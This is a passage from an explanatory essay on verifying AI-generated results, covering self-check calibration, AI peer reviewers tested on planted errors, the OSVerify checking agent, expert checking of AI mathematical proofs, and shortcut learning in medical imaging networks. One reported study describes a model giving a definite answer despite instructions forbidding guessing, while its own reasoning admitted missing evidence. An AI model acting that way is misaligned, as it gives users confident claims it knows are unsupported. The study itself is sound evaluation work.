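Some errors still get through. The solution to the remaining Putnam problem had minor errors, and the model failed to solve the hardest Olympiad problems. All the fully solved problems passed 64 assessments out of 64, but a user would want to know how often a proof that passes all 64 is wrong. Repetition can give a false sense of safety, because if the model never learned to notice a certain kind of fault, all 64 assessments will miss it. They would miss a fault only about once in 18 billion billion cases if each had an independent, even chance of catching it.

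In the last two rounds of training, the models' own labels entirely replaced the experts' scores. The labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks, but if the checker consistently misses some kind of error, training on its labels could make the next version miss it too. Competition problems are also an easier test than research problems, because someone already knows that each has a fairly short solution.

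### Ranking answers and being calibrated

A self-check can also produce a degree of confidence instead of a yes or a no. That number can be good in two ways. It may *rank* answers well, so that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Or it may be *calibrated*, so that it matches the share of answers that turn out right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

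Suppose three systems give the same ten answers, five right and five wrong, and differ only in how confident they are.

| Answer | Correct? | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 99% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 98% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | Yes | 97% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | Yes | 96% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | Yes | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | No | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| 7 | No | 93% | 50% | 20% |
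| 8 | No | 92% | 50% | 20% |
| 9 | No | 91% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | No | 90% | 50% | 20% |

System A ranks its answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. Its average confidence is 94.5 per cent, but only half its answers are right. Someone who accepts every answer above 90 per cent will accept five right answers and four wrong ones. System B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence numbers don't help anyone choose between answers. System C is also calibrated, since four of its five 80 per cent answers are right and one of its five 20 per cent answers is right. It ranks its answers fairly well too.

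A standard way to measure ranking is to take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculate the fraction in which the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The ten answers give 25 such pairs. System A scores 1, System B scores 0.5, and System C scores 0.8. Random confidence values would score 0.5 on average.

System A would be very useful to someone who knew to set the cutoff between 94 and 95 per cent. But finding that cutoff takes far more than ten answers that somebody has already checked by other means. A system that is right only half the time would still get at least four out of five answers right in about 19 per cent of trials, so the figures for System C could easily be due to luck.

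*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this use of self-checks on five small open models. Each model chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and then judged whether that answer was true or false. Phalod used the probability the model gave to "true" as a measure of its confidence, and compared this with measures calculated from the probabilities of the answer options themselves, which need no second question.

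On a set of hard reasoning questions, the ranking score for the model Qwen-7B rose from 0.555 with one of these simpler measures to 0.886 with the self-check. If the model could decline to answer when its confidence was low, it could answer 46 per cent of the questions at a 10 per cent error rate with the self-check, but fewer than 1 per cent with the simpler measure.

The self-check did much worse on questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Qwen-7B scored 0.667, while another of the simpler measures scored 0.742. The smallest model, TinyLlama, scored 0.363, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Phalod warns that the two sets of questions differ in several ways, but we would expect this pattern if self-checks catch slips and miss misconceptions. In some tests, the self-check improved the ranking but made the calibration worse, as in System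 A.

### What a yes or a no is worth

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured both kinds of mistake a self-check can make, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. They asked Google's open model Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, and it answered 75.5 per cent correctly. When shown its answers again, it rejected 32 per cent of the wrong ones (its catch rate) and 2 per cent of the right ones (its false-alarm rate).

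For every 1,000 questions, this works out roughly as follows:

| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong answers | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

When a system endorses its own answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only from 75.5 per cent to about 82. A rejection is much more informative, since about 84 per cent of the rejected answers were wrong. When the researchers asked for a second answer to each question, accuracy rose modestly to 79.2 per cent, whereas models from 2023 had mostly done worse on their second answers.

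Kumaran and colleagues also examined the network's internal numbers just after the end of the answer, before any request to check it. Those numbers predicted which wrong answers the model would later reject with a ranking score of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from outward signs such as the model's stated confidence. When the researchers scrambled the answer, the model could no longer detect its errors, but restoring the internal state at that single position recovered about three-quarters of the ability. The network therefore carries information about its own errors that its stated confidence only partly conveys.

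The internal signal is less useful for telling whether an answer is true. Its score of 0.958 is for predicting the model's own verdict, which was wrong about most of the errors. It scored only 0.614 at predicting which revised answers would be correct, though the outward signs did no better than chance. Reading the signal also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems rarely have.

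In October 2026, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the prominent results among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. As she relates in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), ChatGPT called the result "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it without a complete expert audit. The article does not name the result. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) rightly adds that ChatGPT's answer doesn't prove OpenAI's results wrong.

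The verdict can't count as evidence until someone knows how often the model gives it to sound papers. If the model would call nine in ten manuscripts hallucinations whether they were flawed or sound, its answer carries no information. This could be happening here. Until recently, almost every claimed solution to a famous problem was wrong, so a model could learn to reject such claims without following the argument. We can't infer GPT-5.6 Sol's false-alarm rate from Gemma's low one, because Gemma was judging its own answers to trivia questions, while Sol was judging a research paper produced by another OpenAI model.

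OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the release, but Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". Readers who distrusted every paper in the release would have been badly wrong about some of them.

A reader can test a model's ability to check proofs by giving it a proof known to be sound and a copy with a planted error, then seeing whether its verdicts differ. The reader can also ask the model which exact line of a proof fails and why. If the step it identifies is wrong, the reader can confirm the error directly, without relying on the model's general opinion of the paper.

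### What new evidence does

When a self-check fails, asking again may not help. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) separated the effect of giving a model another turn from the effect of giving it new information. In the paper's artificial tasks, a model saw a table of five candidates and had to report whether exactly one met certain conditions. One entry that could change the answer was marked as not supplied. The instructions explained that this meant "unknown", forbade guessing, and offered a tool that would reveal the entry in a single call.

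The model Qwen3-32B used the tool in most of 512 first responses. In 33, it gave a definite answer without the evidence to support it. In one of these, it wrote in its reasoning that the missing entry could change the outcome, but still treated the entry as a "no".

For each of the 33 answers, Bronder returned to the point in the conversation where it had appeared and continued from there in three ways. The replies had the same form and length and differed by a single character.

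| Reply from the tool | What the model did |
|---|---|
| The entry rules out the answer | Withdrew it in 33 of 33 cases |
| No information | Withdrew it in 0 of 33 cases |
| The entry supports the answer | Kept it in 33 of 33 cases |

Another turn alone changed nothing, but supplying the missing fact made the answer correct in every case. The model kept its answer whenever the new entry supported it, so it was not simply changing its answer because it had been questioned.

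In a separate experiment with 64 tasks, Bronder used a simple program to decide when to fetch the evidence. The program tried each possible value for the missing entry and fetched the evidence if the values led to different answers and the model had already committed to one of those answers. This happened 21 times. Ten of the 21 answers were wrong and eleven were right by luck. After the evidence arrived, all 21 were right. A test of accuracy alone would have counted the eleven lucky guesses as successes.

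The study covers only two models in fixed set-ups. The second, Gemma 4, used the tool in all 512 of its first responses, so it made no unsupported claims to repair. The tasks were also built so that one fact settled each of them, which is seldom true of research. Still, the experiment suggests that when a result looks doubtful, it is more useful to give the system new information, such as a small case worked out by hand or the actual text of a theorem that the proof cites, than to ask whether it is sure.

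## Having other models and human experts read it

Another reader can supply the outside information that a self-check lacks if they notice something the author missed. Two readers who overlook the same errors are little better than one. Researchers can measure what AI readers overlook by planting errors in real papers and counting how many each system finds. The evidence about human experts is mostly individual cases.

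### A hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, took ten psychology papers and put ten errors into each. The first set of errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak made a harder set by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. For example, Litvak deleted the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measurement.

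Eleven systems reviewed the altered papers. Nine were general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some of them run in two settings, and two were commercial reviewing tools. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the eleven found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. Small differences between systems mean little, because a model matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and Litvak only spot-checked the matches.

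All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement about pre-registration (a public record of the planned analysis, made before the study) and the assurance that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about this, but no system did.

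The benchmark did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, so a reader who treated every comment as grounds for rejection would reject every paper. The model found about seven planted errors in each paper. Some of its other comments may point to real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked them.

### Why different readers miss the same errors

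If the eleven systems had missed errors independently of one another, the chance of an error escaping all of them would be the product of their separate miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

Of 100 errors, about 0.015 would then have escaped. Seven did, which is more than 450 times as many.

Part of the reason may be that some errors are harder to find than others. As an invented example, suppose a set of 100 errors contains 50 easy ones, which any reader finds 90 per cent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which any reader finds 10 per cent of the time. Two readers with nothing in common look for them separately.

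| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the set | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Missed by one reader | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Missed by both readers | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

Each of the two readers misses half of the 100 errors. Both miss the same 41, more than the 25 expected if their misses were independent.

The readers may also share a blind spot. Two models that learned from much the same text may both have had little practice at noticing a missing sentence, even if a person would find the gap obvious. The counts look the same under either explanation, so a benchmark that tests only models can't show which is right. If people easily found the seven missed omissions, that would point to a blind spot. Litvak did not test people, but he cites an earlier study in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even with the original document beside the edited one. That makes a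 blind spot more likely.

The difference matters less to someone deciding how far to trust a second opinion. Suppose a system produces 100 sound results and 100 flawed ones, each flawed result contains one error from the table, and the readers never report an error that isn't there. The first reader passes all the sound results and 50 of the flawed ones, so 67 per cent of the results that pass are sound. A second reader would raise that share to 80 per cent if the two readers missed errors independently, but raises it to only 71 per cent with the errors in the table.

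A test on mathematics papers gives similar results. *K2-Horizon* describes MathErrataBench, a set of 717 known issues in 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis. Most come from corrections that the papers' authors made in later versions, so they are more natural than planted errors. Eleven models looked for them, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, found 77.4 per cent. Some issues were evidently much easier to find than others. If the models had missed issues independently, all eleven would have missed fewer than one of the 717, but they missed 72. Independence would also have made it unlikely that all eleven would find even one issue in common, but they found 32.

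The models did better on serious issues, those whose repair would need an essentially new proof or a major loss. Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues, and only one of the 72 issues that every model missed was serious. But Astra found every known issue in only 92 of the 200 papers. It also reported about 15 issues per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models, and the scoring did not penalise extra reports.

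Models had trouble with missing information here too. The average model found 53 per cent of broken proof steps, but only 44 per cent of missing or violated premises and 35 per cent of passages that claimed more than the mathematics supported. Readers should probably check for unstated conditions themselves and compare a paper's introduction with its theorems.

Readers can also agree because they have misread the claim in the same way. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) argue in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that agreement between AI systems is no evidence that they have read a claim as its author meant it. They recommend giving every checking tool the original claim. If a second tool starts from the first tool's version, it repeats any misreading, and its agreement looks like confirmation.

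### Prompts, tools and false flags

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They planted 357 errors in copies of the papers, with at most four in each copy. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and were of four types: false statements about cited work, numerical slips, mathematical mistakes, and general faults such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. The reviewers also read a copy of every paper without planted errors.

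The choice of model made the largest difference, but the instructions often mattered a great deal too. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee's report, while another gave nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. The table shows the share of planted errors that each system found.

| System | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
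|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

In both versions of the astrophysics runs, Claude Code could run programs and download papers. Given the one-sentence request, it read the paper and replied without running anything. Given the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts and found 91 per cent of the numerical errors, but it still never downloaded a cited paper.

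Skepthical, an AI reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, must open the cited papers. In astrophysics papers it found 46.7 per cent of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7 per cent. It had no such advantage in machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training already covered that literature well. Anyone using a model to check references in a field its training covers less well should therefore supply the cited papers.

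A short checklist gets much of the benefit of the long instructions. A 471-word checklist that mainly named the four types of error, with brief examples, raised GPT-5.5's score on astrophysics from 60.5 to 68.9 per cent, which was higher than its score with the full instructions. But the checklist also produced more false flags. With it, 17 to 27 per cent of the flags that the three plain models raised on clean papers were clearly false, compared with 1 to 9 per cent with the one-sentence request.

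These percentages are shares of flags, so they don't show what share of sound papers were wrongly flagged, which is the false-alarm rate. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and the judges, mostly AI models, found about three of them clearly false. That is under 3 per cent of the flags, but if each false flag was in a different paper, a fifth of the papers were affected. Mathematical flags were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, the judges found 30 per cent of them false on the astrophysics papers and 67 per cent on the machine-learning papers. When a model reports a mathematical error, it is therefore worth checking the step in question before rejecting the paper.

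Zubeldia and colleagues also measured how much the errors found by six of the reviewers in the astrophysics papers overlapped. On their scale, 1 means two reviewers found exactly the same errors, and 0 means they overlapped only as much as their catch rates would produce by chance. The pairs scored between 0.2 and 0.54. Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions scored 0.27 overall, but only about 0.04 on citations and on numbers, where one or the other had the highest catch rate. Those low scores are rough estimates, because there were only about 45 errors of each type. Still, a second reader that uses a different method from the first seems a better choice than one that uses the same method and has a slightly higher catch rate.

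### Proposing errors and then testing them

Since AI readers produce so many doubtful comments, something has to sort them. OSVerify, the checking agent that found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, gives this job to a separate step. As Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, explain, finding an error means searching a whole argument, whereas confirming a suspected error means examining one claim. The system works as follows:

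1. A model divides the proof into two consecutive parts, divides each part again, and stops at a set depth or when a part is too small to split.
2. An *error proposer* examines the whole proof and every part, large and small. It can always see the full text. For each suspected error, it names the step and explains why the step might ruin the proof.
3. An *error validator* takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is unreal, minor or substantial. It does this several times, and the share of "substantial" verdicts becomes that error's score.
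4. The proof's score is the highest score of any suspected error. If it reaches a chosen threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof.

The validator has to be strict because the system rejects a proof after one confirmed error. Suppose the proposer raises 40 unfounded suspicions about a sound proof, and the validator has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly confirming each one, independently of the others. The system will then reject the proof about a third of the time.

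Nie and colleagues tested the design on three sets of proofs whose correctness was already known. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. Each method could wrongly reject at most 5 per cent of the sound proofs. The table shows the share of flawed proofs each method caught within that limit, using gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify problems | First Proof problems |
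|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among several verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means a method could stay within the limit only by passing everything. Taking more votes on the whole proof raised the catch rate at first, but it soon levelled off. On the First Proof problems, the ranking score was 0.68 for judging whole proofs and 0.90 for judging specific errors.

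The 5 per cent limit is less certain than it looks because the First Proof set contains only 35 sound proofs. A checker can wrongly reject one of them and stay within the limit. A checker that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound proofs on average would still meet the limit by luck about 12 per cent of the time.

### From a catch rate to a degree of trust

As the invented example of 100 results showed, the value of a pass depends on the base rate as well as on the checker. If *p* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

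share of passed results that are correct = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

The top line counts the sound results that pass, and the bottom line adds the flawed ones that slip through.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 proofs, of which 10 per cent are sound. Suppose also that a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound proofs and catches 58 per cent of flawed ones, the rate measured for OSVerify on the First Proof problems. Then 95 of the 100 sound proofs pass, along with 378 of the 900 flawed ones. Only about 20 per cent of the 473 proofs that pass are sound.

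The next table repeats the calculation for other checkers and for a better system. The catch rates were measured on the First Proof problems, but the base rates and the false-alarm rate are assumed.

| Checker | Catch rate | Passed proofs that are sound, if 10% were sound at first | Passed proofs that are sound, if 50% were sound at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Vote | 35.9% | 14% | 60% |
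| OSVerify | 58.0% | 20% | 69% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 62.3% | 22% | 72% |

If only one proof in ten is sound at the start, a checker must catch almost 99 per cent of the flawed ones for 90 per cent of the proofs it passes to be sound, and none of these methods comes close. They can still save experts a good deal of work. To find one sound proof, an expert would read ten unfiltered proofs, but about seven after the vote and five after OSVerify. However, five of the 100 sound proofs never reach the expert.

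The results of the planted-error benchmarks can't be used directly in this formula. The formula needs a catch rate per paper, while the 71 per cent figure is a catch rate per error. These rates differ because a paper with several errors gives a reviewer several chances to find one. The formula also needs a false-alarm rate for whole papers, which Litvak did not measure.

### OSVerify on research papers

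With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in new research that other AI readers had missed. The number-theory paper that passed twelve rounds of AI review was an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. Liu, one of the paper's three authors, reports that the rounds used Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. OSVerify, running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

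As with repeated self-checks, extra rounds add little if they all share a blind spot, and the same three systems did all twelve.

In another case that Liu describes, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof in representation theory and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found a second error that broke the argument. Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify inside a problem-solving system, where it helped settle three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a large body of work linking number theory with other fields. Human experts confirmed those proofs.

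Like the eleven preprints, these are selected successes reported by people close to the system. Liu co-wrote the Manin draft and belongs to the team that built OSVerify. The benchmark results are better evidence because they include sound proofs, although they too come from the developers. An outside group could test the claim by running OSVerify and its rivals, with equal computing time, on papers whose errors only the testers know.

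### Nine mathematicians and one disproof

The clearest example of experts checking an AI result began in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

He had found a simple upper limit. Two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two places, so any two of the *n* points have at most two shared partners, meaning points that lie one unit from both. Suppose each point has about *d* partners. It is then a shared partner for about *d*²/2 pairs, which makes *nd*²/2 over all the points. There are about *n*²/2 pairs, each with at most two shared partners, so *nd*²/2 can't exceed about *n*². Therefore *d* is at most about √(2*n*), and the number of unit distances, *nd*/2, grows no faster than *n*^(3/2).

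Erdős also used a square grid to produce many unit distances. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, every point well inside the grid has 12 others exactly one unit away, because 25 can be written as 5² + 0² and as 3² + 4². Other spacings give more, and with the best one the number of unit distances among *n* points grows like *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c*. This is only slightly faster than *n*, since the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI's model constructed arrangements that do. For some fixed positive δ, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances.

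The question is about points in the plane, but the construction uses algebraic number theory, so a checker has to understand both. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, give a short proof that they understood and verified themselves. They describe this proof as a somewhat simpler and more general version of the model's argument, and they follow it with their individual reflections.

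Rewriting a proof in this way is a more demanding check than reading it. To generalise an argument, a mathematician has to know which of its assumptions are necessary, and to simplify it, which steps can be left out. The result also no longer depends on the model's text, so the conjecture is still false even if that text contains a small error that the nine corrected or avoided. But their paper doesn't show that every line of the original is correct.

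One of the nine soon wrote a sequel, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026), and Terence Tao published his own "digestion" of the constructions in July. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) cites both. People who build on a construction usually have to work through at least part of it, though a citation does not prove that anybody rechecked the argument. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic also reported that its model Claude Mythos had found a slightly weaker disproof on its own.

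Few results will get this treatment. The problem was famous, the method was new, and nine busy experts thought the proof deserved their time.

### Correct proofs that teach little

Experts can accept a proof and learn almost nothing from it. For example, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, few mathematicians believe OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript of September 2026 is wrong, mainly because the accompanying Lean code compiled. But Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

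A proof can establish its conclusion without explaining which idea made the proof possible or where else that idea might work. Human authors normally add this explanation because they write for other mathematicians. Rewarding a model only for correct proofs does less to encourage it.

Some evidence suggests that models also build proofs differently from humans. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* describes an experiment in which three models proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what came earlier in the book. About 40 per cent of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent in the standard human version. The human proofs relied more on theorems Euclid had already proved. Citing a theorem helps the reader because it replaces a chain of reasoning with a familiar fact. If a proof derives that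 fact again from the basic assumptions, the reader has to recognise it unaided. Elementary geometry may not be a good guide to current research, but the finding fits what mathematicians say about the longer papers.

Liu gives an example of what experts can add. Mathematicians assign a certain polynomial to every matroid, an abstract structure that generalises independent directions in space. One conjecture was that all the roots of this polynomial are real numbers. Another was that its coefficients are log-concave, meaning that the square of each is at least the product of its two neighbours. Liu's group gave the first conjecture to Rethlas, an agent that writes and checks proofs, and it found a counterexample in just under five hours.

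The human authors then worked out why the counterexample was possible and turned it into a general method, which they used to show that the coefficients need not even rise to a single peak and then fall. For polynomials of this kind, real roots imply log-concave coefficients, and log-concave coefficients imply a single peak, so the new result refuted both conjectures. Rethlas answered the question it was given but did not identify that its construction was relevant to the second conjecture. A reviewer who checked only whether the counterexample was correct would also have missed this.

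### What expert reading costs

AI reviews cost far less than expert time and are easier to get. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper and the most expensive tool, Refine.ink, about 50 dollars. If a serious expert reading takes 40 hours, an assumption that may be low for a long proof, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need nearly 29,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. Very few people are qualified to read any particular manuscript. Nie and colleagues cite the mathematician Cohn's warning that people who release AI-generated solutions without verifying them can shift a great deal of work onto everyone else.

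Experts therefore have to choose what to read. Kevin Buzzard looked quickly through thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts and thought seven were relevant. A quick read like this identifies the papers that deserve more time, but it can't establish that any of them is correct. An expert who has "looked at" a paper may have spent an hour on the introduction or months reconstructing the proof, so it helps to ask which.

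AI readers can save experts time. With the assumed 40 hours per paper and one sound paper in ten, an expert would spend 400 hours to find a sound paper without screening, and about 200 hours if OSVerify had screened the papers with the catch rate in the table above. An AI reader can also point to a specific step that looks wrong, which an expert can often judge without reading the rest. Checking false flags uses up some of the time saved.

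Experts also miss errors. Researchers corrected most of the 717 issues in MathErrataBench only after posting their preprints, even though they knew their own work better than anyone. The benchmark's designers chose papers with known issues, so we can't use it to estimate how often preprints usually contain errors. The benchmarks in this section also don't test human referees and models on the same errors, so they can't show which are better at finding them.

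Even thorough refereeing can fail to settle whether a very long proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof, part of it joint work with his student Samuel Ferguson, had about 250 pages of text and some three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but that they could not certify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy to continue. The journal published a version of the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to have a computer check every step, and the project finished in 2014.

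## Testing a pattern that nobody can put into words

Unlike Hales's proof, which had more steps than its referees could check, a trained network that only predicts well has no steps to check, and a test of its predictions can mislead. The test cases may overlap with the training cases, or the network may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts well in the data at hand for a reason unrelated to the question. And if a system tries enough patterns, one will fit by luck. Researchers have checks for all these problems, and sometimes they can also turn the pattern into a statement that someone can prove.

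### Held-out data and leaks

A network with enough weights can memorise its training cases, so only its accuracy on held-out cases is evidence that it has found a pattern. If a guess is right 25 per cent of the time, guessing on 400 held-out cases would give about 100 right answers and very rarely more than 125, so a network that gets 312 right has picked up some regularity. Failure is less informative, because a network that does no better than chance may have missed a real pattern that was too complicated for it, as Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) point out in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*.

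*Data leakage* occurs when information about the held-out answers reaches the network by another route. Duplicates are a common cause. If a hospital has five X-rays of one patient, and some are used for training and others for testing, the network can do well by recognising the patient. Dividing the data by patient instead of by image prevents this.

Copies can be harder to spot in mathematics. Elliptic curves, which are equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*, fall into families called isogeny classes. Curves in the same class share the list of numbers that researchers usually feed to a network. In *Murmurations of elliptic curves* (2022), He, Lee and colleagues kept only one curve from each class. Davies and colleagues, who generated random knots by computer, dropped any knot whose measurements all matched those of an earlier one.

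A leak can also come from a definition. *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (Wachs, 2026) withdraws an earlier version's claim that the order of an elliptic curve's Tate–Shafarevich group carried information that the other standard quantities lacked. The value in the tables is calculated from four of those other quantities, so it can't contain any information that the four together do not. Similarly, a network that predicts people's body mass index from their height and weight has only recovered the formula used to fill in the column. Held-out data would not reveal this, because the formula holds there too.

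Held-out data also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. If researchers adjust a network every time they see its held-out score, they gradually fit it to those cases. A common remedy is to keep another set that nobody looks at until the end.

### A shortcut that passes the test

Suppose a network learns to tell from photographs whether a leaf carries a virus. Laboratory staff photographed most of the infected leaves on white card, while a field team photographed most of the healthy ones on grey card. The 1,000 held-out photographs have the same mix of leaves and backgrounds as the training data.

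| | White card | Grey card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected leaves | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Healthy leaves | 50 | 450 | 500 |

A network that uses only the card, classifying a leaf as infected whenever the card is white, gets 900 of these right. Another network uses the spots on the leaf and gets 800 right. Choosing between them by held-out accuracy would wrongly favor the first.

A new farm then sends 1,000 photographs, all taken on white card, and half of them show infected leaves. The network that relies on the card classifies every leaf as infected and scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing at random. The one that relies on spots still scores about 80 per cent, provided the virus causes the same spots on the new farm.

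The held-out test could not expose the shortcut because the held-out photographs came from the same collection and had the same link between card and virus. Data from a new source helps only if it lacks that link. Photographs from a second laboratory with the same habits would have given the same 90 per cent, so it helps to find out how the new data was collected before treating it as an independent test.

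A simple baseline might have caught the problem without any new data. A one-line rule based on the card's colour also scores 90 per cent, which is a good reason to suspect a complicated network that does no better. Splitting the results by card also reveals the problem. Among the photographs on white card, the network calls all 50 healthy leaves infected, so it can't tell them from sick ones. A researcher could also cover the leaf, or move it onto a different background, and see whether the accuracy changes. But all these checks depend on somebody first suspecting the card.

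### Two kinds of network that read X-rays

Something very similar happened with pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, 2018). About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the National Institutes of Health images.

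The network's ranking score (the chance that it rates a random image with pneumonia above a random one without) was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked each image by the pneumonia rate of its hospital would have scored 0.861 on the first test. Networks could tell where an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. One clue was the metal marker that radiographers place near the edge of the picture to show left and right.

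A score of 0.815 is well above chance, so the network had learned something about pneumonia as well. Other differences between the hospitals could also explain part of the drop. To test the shortcut more directly, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. The held-out score was higher than with a balanced training set, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital to predict the disease.

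*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports a pattern that did hold at new hospitals. The networks predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays with ranking scores between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from outside sources. Radiologists can't do this and don't know what the networks are responding to.

The team looked hard for a shortcut. Body mass index alone predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with a score of 0.61. The networks still predicted race when the researchers filtered the images until experts could no longer recognise them as X-rays. The signal did not come from any single part of the body.

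The race networks stayed accurate at other hospitals, unlike the pneumonia network, which had a shortcut that people could name. Nobody could say what the race networks were using, and their accuracy does not show that it was something in the anatomy. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the scores of such networks shift with the contrast of the image and with how much of the body is in the frame, so part of the signal may come from how staff take and process the pictures. If many hospitals share those practices, a test at another hospital would not expose them.

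Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that networks that diagnose disease also pick up demographic information, and that this can lead to different error rates for different groups. Researchers could even out the error rates at the original hospital, but the correction often did not hold at others.

Above-chance accuracy proves little by itself. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The ranking scores were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Diet presumably leaves no such signs in the knee, but the images contain traces of where and how staff took them, and diet varies from place to place.

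### How many patterns the system tried

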